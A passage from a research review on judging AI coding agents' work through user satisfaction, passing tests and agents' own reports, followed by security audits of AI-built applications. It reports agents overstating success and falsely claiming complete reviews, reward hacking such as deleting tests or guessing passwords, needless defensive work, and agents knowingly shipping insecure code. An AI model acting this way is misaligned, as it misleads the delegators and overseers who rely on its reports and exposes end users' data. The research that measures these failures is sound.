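Satisfaction is only loosely related even to the time people think they have saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), which covers 2,898 engineers using GitHub Copilot, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour. The correlation between the two answers was 0.34, so perceived time saved accounts for only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction.

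Developers' opinions of their code may depend partly on how productive they feel. *AI Tools in Software Development* (2026) found that developers who thought AI made them more productive also tended to think it improved their code. Both are self-ratings, so a generally good opinion of the tool could explain the association even if the code was no different. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared survey opinions with logs of developers' activity. Of the survey respondents, 48.4% thought AI had improved the quality of their code and 9.7% thought it had made it worse. The logs showed no trend in how often AI users debugged, while people who did not use AI debugged less over time. This neither supports nor refutes the favorable opinions, because developers may debug more when their code has more faults or when they look harder for them.

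The largest set of satisfaction ratings for agents' individual jobs comes from *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 36,000 sessions with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Users could give the agent one to five stars each time it stopped work. The average was 4.07, but users rated only about 5% of interactions.

These ratings ranked models differently from automated tests. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 (both now old models) on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven corresponding groups of tasks. This does not show that users were wrong, because the benchmark tasks were not the jobs they rated, and they may have valued something the benchmarks do not measure, such as how well the agent responds to corrections.

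*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing satisfaction with the quality of the same work. It studies unnecessary defensive work, such as guarding against a failure that the project already rules out or backing up files that the user has decided to delete. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 agent runs, half with such work and half without, all of which had passed their tests. Each run received two ratings, and the developers did not know which model had produced it or how the researchers had classified it.

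| Unnecessary defensive work | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) | Would accept as is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 78% |
| Minor | 3.05 | 52% |
| Clear | 2.20 | 27% |

Overall, runs with unnecessary work scored 1.27 points lower. In the agent experiment described earlier, confidence in correct and defective work differed by only about 0.2 points on a scale of the same length. So experienced developers can tell better work from worse well, even when the tests don't detect the difference. If 30% of an agent's jobs contained unnecessary work and a delegator accepted jobs at the rates these developers gave, about 17% of the accepted jobs would still contain it.

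This result is limited, however. Luo and colleagues tied the satisfaction scale to maintainability, runtime and the corrections needed, so it is closer to a professional appraisal than to a customer's star rating. An experienced reader can also see needless guards and backups in the code. Since all the work had passed its tests, the study can't show whether developers would have been less satisfied with code that was wrong.

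Choosing between two finished applications is closer to how a vibe coder judges. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), people compared pairs of web applications that AI had built to the same requirement. Their preferences matched the benchmark's automated scores on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%), compared with about half expected from guessing. Annotators had reviewed and corrected every vote to remove careless ones, so raw votes might match the scores less often.

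Voters' choices matched the scores on 49 of the 50 pairs where the scores differed most, and on about 81% of the other 147. In the one exception among the 50, the voter chose an application that looked polished but crashed when the user tried its main function, rather than a plainer-looking one that worked.

People's preferences reflect correctness, not just appearance, at least when researchers pool many preferences to compare models. *SWE-IF* (2025), a comparison of 31 language models, found that correctness and instruction-following together predicted human preferences substantially better than either did alone. A delegator has only her own judgement of one job, which is much noisier.

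Maintainability seems to influence people's preferences less. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes an AI judge that predicts which of two pieces of AI-generated software people will prefer. It is instructed to put correctness, interface design and appearance ahead of maintainability and efficiency, unless the request mentions those, and to rely more on screenshots than on the structure of the code. These instructions are designed to predict votes and don't measure what voters noticed, but they suggest that the code itself has little influence on how people vote.

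### What a satisfied user can tell us

A user's satisfaction is good evidence that the work took her little effort, that she found the experience pleasant, and that the result visibly fits her request. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), developers' comments about the quality of AI output were evenly split between satisfied and dissatisfied, while all but one of those who commented on efficiency valued it.

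Satisfaction can also fall when nothing is wrong with the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a general-purpose agent for everyday tasks such as planning a schedule or emailing a professor. When the agent acted without first showing them what it would do, students regretted delegating the task, even where they rated the output a success. They trusted the agent least on the email task (3.10 out of 5), where they also most wanted it to ask first (4.65). These complaints were about control, which matters but isn't a property of the finished work.

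An agent can save a delegator the same effort whether its work is sound or defective, so gratitude for that saving doesn't indicate quality. The bicycle shop's owner can reasonably be grateful to an agent that builds her booking site in half an hour, because it spares her weeks of labour or a large bill whether or not two customers can book the same slot. The same applies to preferences. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most participants preferred working with Copilot, although it improved neither their speed nor their success.

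Selection makes the averages look better than they would if everyone who has tried an agent were surveyed. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, which left out people who gave up after a bad result. Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own channels, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the survey's respondents are not a random sample of developers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Daily use may improve people's opinions, but people who like a tool are also more likely to use it every day.

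It is harder to tell whether the jobs people rate are typical of all their jobs. Chen and colleagues found that rated sessions contained more messages from the user than unrated ones but were otherwise similar on the features they compared. Those features described only the conversation and the agent's behaviour, so they can't show whether the rated code had as many hidden faults as the unrated code.

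Missing feedback is the most serious weakness, because a larger or more representative sample would not fix it. The OpenHands users rated the agent's work as soon as it stopped, before later use could expose a fault. Chen and colleagues sensibly chose that moment so that each rating would refer to a specific job. In their illustration of the rating screen, the request for stars appears directly below a closing message in which the agent calls a new login system thoroughly tested and "production-ready with proper security measures". A user who has just read that and seen the login page work has no reason to give fewer stars for a vulnerability. Asking her again after six months would help only with faults that had surfaced by then.

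### Are users the right judges of usefulness?

One objection is that software is meant to be useful to the person who asked for it, so users are the right judges and hidden tests are a poor substitute. Much of this is right. The shop owner knows whether the site has cut the number of phone calls she has to answer, and no benchmark contains that information. A throwaway program for sorting one folder of photographs doesn't need to be maintainable. The developers in *ParanoiaEval* were also right to mark down work that had passed every test. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly treats preference and correctness as separate measurements of AI-built applications, because two applications can meet the same requirements and still differ greatly in how usable they are.

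But users themselves want more than they can see. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed 99 experienced developers. Sixty-seven named qualities of the software, especially correctness and readability, among the things they cared about when using agents. Thirty-seven mentioned other things, such as productivity. If a delegator wants correct code and is satisfied with code that is wrong, her satisfaction doesn't show that the code was good enough for her, because she would change her mind if she knew it was wrong.

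She is also a better judge of how useful the site has been so far than of how useful it will be. If it has taken bookings without trouble for a month, it has been useful for that month, but her satisfaction gives her no special insight into whether it will still work when a second mechanic joins. Being the user doesn't make her a good judge of how much better off she is than she would have been without the agent, either. Developers in METR's trial, for example, misjudged how AI affected the time their work took.

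Some of the extra work and risk also falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites monitoring data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells such monitoring. Up to May 2026, individual developers kept their gains in output, while time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. The data don't show that AI caused these increases. But a developer can truthfully report that an agent saves her time while a colleague spends longer reviewing what it wrote. The owner of the booking site can also be truthful about her phone calls, but nobody has asked the customers whose numbers the site may expose.

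## How far can passing tests and the agent's own report be trusted?

Most delegators judge finished work by whether its tests pass and what the agent says about it. These cues are usually accurate on small, clearly described tasks, because agents get most of that work right anyway. They are much less reliable on larger tasks, where agents' own tests often pass on defective work and agents often report doing more than they did.

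### Work that passes its tests and is still rejected

In METR's March 2026 maintainer study, mentioned earlier, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 real issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

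Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, and METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%, meaning they accepted its changes half as often as the human-written ones. After this adjustment, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

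Hiding the source mattered because reviewers tend to be stricter with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The split was 81 to 39 for added tests and 146 to 21 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

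Maintainers in METR's study rejected some changes mainly because they did not fix the issue or had bugs, some because they broke other code, and some because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing changes had faults in their core function. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. Since some rejections were about style, the gap in correctness alone must be smaller than 24 points.

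METR does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on agents, because the agents had no chance to revise their work and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, and the tasks were small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from late 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the study with later models.

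### Tests that the agent writes itself

The tests in METR's study came from the projects. A vibe coder seldom has such tests, so when an agent reports that all tests pass, they are usually tests the agent wrote for its own code. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, measured how much those tests reveal. They had ten agents build 73 software features over a total of 263 stages. In one feature, the agent first added a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for uploaded files. Each agent built on its own earlier code and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests.

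| How the stage ended | Share that passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's own tests passing | 52.7% |
| Agent's own tests failing | 45.2% |
| Own tests passing, previous stage sound | 71.3% |
| Own tests passing, previous stage defective | 24.5% |

These figures imply that the agent's own tests ended up passing in about 77% of the sound stages and about 70% of the defective ones. A delegator who accepted only stages with passing tests would lower the defective share of accepted stages from 49.6% to 47.3%. Stronger models did better work, but their tests were not necessarily more informative. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of the stages where its own tests passed and in 68.1% of those where they failed.

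One reason is that an agent writes the code and the tests from the same reading of the request. Suppose the owner of the booking site asks for cancelled appointments to free their slots, and the agent takes this to apply only to cancellations made a day ahead. Its code and its test will both follow that misreading, so the test will pass. Testing every requirement helps only a little. When an agent's tests covered all the stated requirements, 54.9% of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some.

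Errors from earlier stages made the results worse. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents got 62.7% of first stages right but only 28.5% of complete features. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of complete features.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. It had run the same test on the original code to check this in only 23 of those stages. A delegator who reads in a summary that the remaining failures are unrelated should therefore ask how the agent established that.

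*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) shows how a defensible reading of the instructions can lead to passing tests and the wrong result. Four agents worked on small web applications, in some runs with a file of general rules. One rule required a unique code from the caller for any operation that might be retried, such as a payment, so that the system would not carry it out twice. One agent, Codex CLI, also demanded this code where the task did not require it. Its own tests passed, but many of the hidden tests failed because they were based on the task and did not send the code. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, the agent reported the work complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. These 11 steps came from only four applications, because the first mistake carried over into later steps. The other three agents had no such cases in the main experiment.

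Without the rules file, the four agents passed an average of 98.2% of the hidden tests by the final step. These applications had roughly 60 to 120 lines in their main file, and the tasks described the required behaviour precisely. A typical stage in Wang and colleagues' experiment required more than 400 lines of changes. Work that passes all its tests is therefore much more likely to be sound on a small, precisely described job than on a large one, even if the tests are no better at finding faults.

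### Getting the same result again

A delegator might run the agent a second time and take a matching result as confirmation. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested how consistent failures are by having four models each attempt 50 bug fixes five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. Another 750 runs added special instructions.

| Model | Runs that returned a change | Runs that passed the hidden tests | Tasks where all five runs returned a change and none passed |
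|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 always returned a change, so anyone counting finished jobs would have seen a perfect record. Gemini returned a change least often but solved more tasks than GPT-5. The 19 tasks in the last column account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. For most tasks, either all five of a model's runs passed or none did, so getting the same result from a second run gives little reassurance.

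Mehta attributes the repeated failures to a fixed misreading of the task, because a model's failed attempts at one bug were far more alike than its attempts at different bugs. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug, right or wrong, are likely to change the same file and use the same names. But two instructions meant to prevent misreadings made little difference. GPT-5 solved 46.0% of tasks when told to first state its understanding of the bug and 44.0% when told to first write a failing test.

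Mehta also gave the agents reports of bugs that had already been fixed. Every model still changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of runs, so a delegator can't even assume that a change an agent made was needed.

### When the tests are wrong

Some work that fails hidden tests is good. OpenAI audited the 731 public programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by researchers reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

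Many of the faults penalise good work. Some tests require implementation details that the task never mentioned, and some tasks leave out requirements that the tests check for. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem the engineers named most often. Correcting the tests would therefore raise some results and lower others.

Overly strict tests cannot explain the rejections in METR's study, because the maintainers turned down work that had passed. METR also had them review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid solution for only one issue. Overly strict tests could, however, explain some of the failures in Mehta's study. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. Mehta believes the obvious reading of the bug report is wrong in these tasks, but tests that reject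 good solutions would produce the same pattern.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the hidden tests were unfair in 60 stages where these failed even though the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed. The written specification stated the correct behavior in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. In 18% of the failed stages, the hidden tests could not be compiled, most often because the agent's code lacked a name they relied on or used a different format. These failures may matter less to a user, because the feature might still work for someone clicking through the application.

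### How sure the agent says it is

A delegator who cannot evaluate the tests can ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A second agent running the same model read the finished change and estimated the chance that it was correct. It could explore the code but not run the tests.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate | Discrimination | Discrimination when asked to look for bugs |
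|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident, and their estimates were not much better than guessing at telling good work from bad. Guessing scores 0.5 on the pairwise measure of discrimination introduced earlier.

The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may exaggerate the agents' overconfidence. If the tests wrongly rejected good work on 30% of the tasks, the most extreme case, true success rates would be 65% for GPT-5.2 Codex and 57% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to their own estimates. Gemini 3 Pro's would be 52%, still far below its 77% estimate. The real correction must be much smaller, because some broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, and agents solve some of the others. Faulty tests would also lower the discrimination scores, because an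 agent can't predict an arbitrary rejection.

Estimates made before any code existed were slightly better at telling successes from failures (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), though the difference could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible change may itself raise confidence. In one task, the first estimate was 45%, because the fix depended on an exact name that the agent had no way to look up. After reading a reasonable-looking solution, the reviewing agent put the chance of success at 82%, but the solution was wrong.

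Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer asked to look for bugs noticed that a later step would discard the new information, and gave the fix 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the request lowered estimates about as much for good work (11 points) as for bad (12 points), so they became better calibrated but no better at separating good work from bad. With the other two models, estimates fell more for bad work than for good (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), but the samples were too small to rule out chance.

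### What agents' reports get wrong

Delegators see a written report far more often than a percentage. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared one report from each of 435 real sessions in the *SWE-chat* collection with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

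A report can misstate a detail of sound work, so this does not mean that 37% of the work was defective. To see what kinds of errors occur, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims from sessions where a user objected and the agent then admitted the error. A claim could fall into more than one category.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and said all results would appear, but the page still requested 100 |
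| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the old one |

Many of these claims accompanied real work and passing tests. In one session the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. The user found out because the pull request still showed conflicts.

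Dealing with an error of this kind took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent activity. The average was nearly 13 minutes because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only errors that users caught, so they can't be used to estimate the harm from unnoticed ones.

Someone with access to the record can check an agent's report against it, and AI can do much of this work. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. With instructions based on the types of error they had identified, it found 87%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

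In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler claim, that the agent had read everything it was supposed to. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

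Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 409 of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. Agents covered every file in only 366 runs, so an explicit claim to have read everything was false more often than true.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to split the work among several helper agents generally increased coverage. But when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

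These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thorough reading after simpler ones did not reliably produce over-claims. The agent could still always have reported accurately, since the record showed which files it had opened. In Dhuri's experiment, however, nothing the agent ran revealed the fault, so even an accurate report of its tests would have misled the delegator.

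### Why training can reward work that looks finished

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another model. If it gives high scores to work that only appears to meet the request, training makes that kind of work more likely too.

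If the grader is a set of tests, a model can score well by writing code that passes them but doesn't do what the user asked. Suppose a test for the booking site requests Monday at ten and expects the reply "confirmed". Code that replies "confirmed" to every request would pass. The model could also pass by deleting the test, if nothing in the training setup prevents it. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, where doing the work properly takes the most effort.

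When a person or model grades an agent by reading its account of its work, a persuasive account can earn the reward. This problem predates coding agents. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier assistant, SALMON, that called its own answers helpful or perfect until its developers added a rule against self-praise. In the more recent Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict the output of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Smyth and colleagues, found that training on human approval can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct.

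According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and the company blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such rewards caused the over-claims in their own experiment. They suggest that training tasks may instead be so easy that a model nearly always does what it reports, so training never penalises a false report. False reports of finished work would then appear only later, on longer and more tedious tasks.

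Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes training that rewarded the wrong behaviour. A small share of the training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and attempts that guessed common passwords scored better. Anthropic then tested the model in a setting where training had not rewarded guessing, and it tried to guess the login details in every run. Anthropic has removed the faulty tasks from later training.

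The same document reports that at the start of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned about how its work would be graded in most of the long programming tasks, even when the task mentioned no grader. Anthropic thinks most such cases do not involve cheating. But a model that takes the grader into account could learn to satisfy the grader specifically, and a delegator sees only some of what a grader in training can check.

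### Do newer models report more accurately?

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than the company's previous models did. Its rate of successful cheating in training was also at or near the lowest of any recent model. But it was more likely than recent Claude models to state something false when its instructions told it to and the harm seemed low.

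A small experiment with a much weaker model shows that over-claiming is not inevitable. *Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B programming tasks with contradictory tests, so no honest solution could pass them all. The model did not hide the failure in any of 36 runs, which suggests a true rate below about 8% in that setup. When instructed to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that instruction, it marked the work as done in 4 of 12 runs but still disclosed the problem in its report. The model could see the failing tests, which made the failure easier to report than a gap it would have had to look for.

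Progress on one measure may not carry over to another. OpenAI trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, to reduce its false claims. But Smyth and colleagues found that in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, the later GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

Claude Fable 5's results differ even more between tests. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the model's 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. The model may well summarise its code much more honestly than older ones did, but a delegator who asks it to check a whole project still cannot assume that it has opened every file.

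## What security flaws can an application have while appearing to work?

An application can do everything its owner asks and still expose its customers' data or let a stranger take control of it. Much of security consists of refusing requests, but an owner who tries out her own site usually makes only requests it should grant.

Suppose each booking on the bicycle shop's site has its own page, with the booking number at the end of the web address. Before showing booking 1041, the site should check that the visitor has logged in and that she is allowed to see that booking. The agent wrote only the first check.

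| Request | Site with both checks | Site without the second check |
|---|---|---|
| The owner opens any booking | Shows it | Shows it |
| A customer opens his own booking | Shows it | Shows it |
| A customer changes 1041 to 1042 in the address | Refuses | Shows a stranger's name and phone number |

The owner's testing covers the first two rows, where the two sites behave identically. Changing the number herself would not reveal the flaw, because she is allowed to see every booking, so the page should open. She would have to log in as one customer and ask for another customer's booking, and she has little reason to try that unless she already suspects the check is missing.

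People leave out such checks too. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes an old flaw in Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling home devices. The program offered its error log at a web address that bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. A logged-in user who opened the log would have seen nothing unusual.

### An audit of 200 live applications

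The most direct evidence of how often such flaws reach the public comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, whose audit procedure an earlier section described. The researchers searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for traces left by two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed very small, very large and poorly documented ones, then kept those in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, about 96% of them web-based. The median project took a little over eight days from first change to last.

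The AI auditors produced 11,150 reports on the 200 live applications in the audit. The researchers merged duplicates and kept only flaws that AI had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent tried to confirm these and kept 1,287, of which the two human reviewers accepted 1,186 as vulnerabilities.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. The reviewers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high. Three categories accounted for 60% of the total:

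| Category | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 (28.6%) | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 (16.8%) | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 (14.8%) | 51.5% |

The bicycle shop's site has broken access control, which means it does not properly check what a visitor may see or change. A site with an injection flaw treats text from outside as instructions. For example, a customer could type program code into the notes field of a booking, and the code would run in the owner's browser when she opened the booking. Ordinary notes display correctly, so the field appears to work. A site with an authentication failure does not reliably establish who the visitor is. Logging in with the right password does not show the owner whether the site rejects a wrong one.

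These figures do not show that agents build less secure applications than people do, because the researchers did not audit a matched group of human-built sites. They printed figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, beside their own, but they warn against comparing the two directly. The datasets differ greatly in scope and in the methods used to find flaws. OWASP's figure for broken access control is 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the audit. Four AI audits per application might well find many flaws in small human-built sites too.

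The 200 applications may not be typical of vibe-coded software either. All of their code was public, and private business applications may get more or less review. The 90% rule also excluded projects in which people had rewritten much of the agent's code, perhaps to make it safer. The main findings were similar for Claude Code and Lovable projects, so they probably aren't due to one tool alone.

The audit's count of vulnerabilities looks fairly complete. Two outside security researchers examined 20 applications without seeing the audit's results and found no vulnerability it had missed. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%.

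The lack of a human comparison matters less for judging impressions. The owners had accepted all 200 applications by publishing them, and 91% of these were defective if a single vulnerability counts as a defect. We can't tell from this what share of flaws the owners caught, because nobody knows how many they fixed before publishing. Some owners may also have knowingly published an unsafe demonstration.

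### Why the flaws do not show

By reading the code, its history and its comments, the researchers traced each vulnerability to one of eight causes.

| Cause | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The agent broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 55.5% |
| The design was good enough only for a demonstration | 14.7% |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it | 9.3% |
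| A fix for a visible problem weakened a protection | 8.4% |
| The agent left a security step to the user, who did not do it | 6.1% |
| The agent postponed a security task and never returned to it | 4.2% |
| The code relied on something that does not exist | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were unsafe | 0.8% |

Few people requesting a booking site would think to specify security rules such as storing passwords in scrambled form and checking permissions on the server as well as in the visitor's browser. In one audited application, the agent displayed a reply from another service without first neutralising any program code in it. Ordinary replies look the same with or without that step.

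Forgotten tasks were rare, but 90% of the resulting vulnerabilities were rated critical or high. One login page had a comment to add the password check later, once the database had a place for passwords. Until then, the code logged in anyone who gave a registered email address. An owner who typed her email and password would get in, as she expected.

Agents introduced some security flaws while fixing problems the user could see. When a login service kept returning an error, one agent added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The error went away, so a user who tested the fix by logging in would have judged it a success. Reporting visible faults can therefore make an application less secure if the agent's quickest fix is to remove a protection.

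Applications built only to a demonstration standard often look secure even in their code. One application passed the secret tokens that gave access to users' accounts through a function called "encrypt", then stored them in the browser. The function only encoded the tokens in base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. The application could still read the tokens, so everything worked.

The less common causes of security flaws also leave an application appearing to work. One agent added a key check to a new group of functions but left 11 older ones open, and those kept working as before. Another agent called an encryption function that does not exist. The program caught the resulting error and continued without encrypting anything.

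The split between causes is less certain than the number of flaws. The researchers could identify a postponed task or an unsafe instruction only if some trace of it survived in the project. Otherwise, the same flaw could look like a broken unstated rule, so the 55.5% share for that cause may be too high and the other shares too low.

### Recognising a risk without fixing it

The researchers tested whether agents would repeat their mistakes by restoring 70 projects to their state before a particular vulnerability appeared and asking for the same function. Across 1,680 runs with varied prompts, models and harnesses, the vulnerability came back in 434 (25.8%). In 90 of these (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk while working but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

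In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, some of the three identical runs produced secure code and others didn't. So an owner whose last site was safe can't assume that the next one will be, even if she makes the same request.

Agents can find many more of their own flaws when asked. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed security-critical code from real C and C++ projects and had agents write replacements. Whenever the new code was vulnerable to a known attack, they asked the agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the three models they questioned identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases.

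| Model | Identified the flaw when asked | Warned of it in the closing message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 11.8% |

The audit's 20.7% is much lower because it counts only risks that agents brought up themselves. Both results mean that a closing message with no warning is little evidence of security, even when the agent can find the flaw. However, Sun and colleagues did not ask agents that had written secure code the same question, so their result doesn't show how often an agent would report a nonexistent bug. A delegator who can't read code would have trouble telling these false reports from accurate ones.

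A model can explain a safe practice and still not follow it in code. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this the "knowledge–actuation gap". One reason may be that agents copy the code already in a project. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it wasn't. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

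When asked why they had written the code as they did, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the comparison between the two versions supports it. The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application beside unrelated ones. When those were insecure, the share of new applications that were both working and secure was an average of 3.4 percentage points lower than when agents built the application on its own. A vibe coder who keeps extending one application is closer to the first situation, so the agent may copy a flaw in an early feature into later ones.

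Work meant to improve security can also add flaws. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 cases in which agents' code passed its checks but did not achieve its security aim. In 52 of them, the agent's repair introduced a new vulnerability.

### Scoring function and security on the same work

Some benchmarks test both whether code works and whether it is secure, while an audit looks only for flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for features in open-source Python projects. A human programmer had once written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The agent writes the feature afresh from a description of what it should do. Hidden tests then check whether the new code works and whether it has the old vulnerability.

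Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs newer models on these tasks. The March 2026 scores below come from its leaderboard, and the later ones come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
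| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code (March 2026) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

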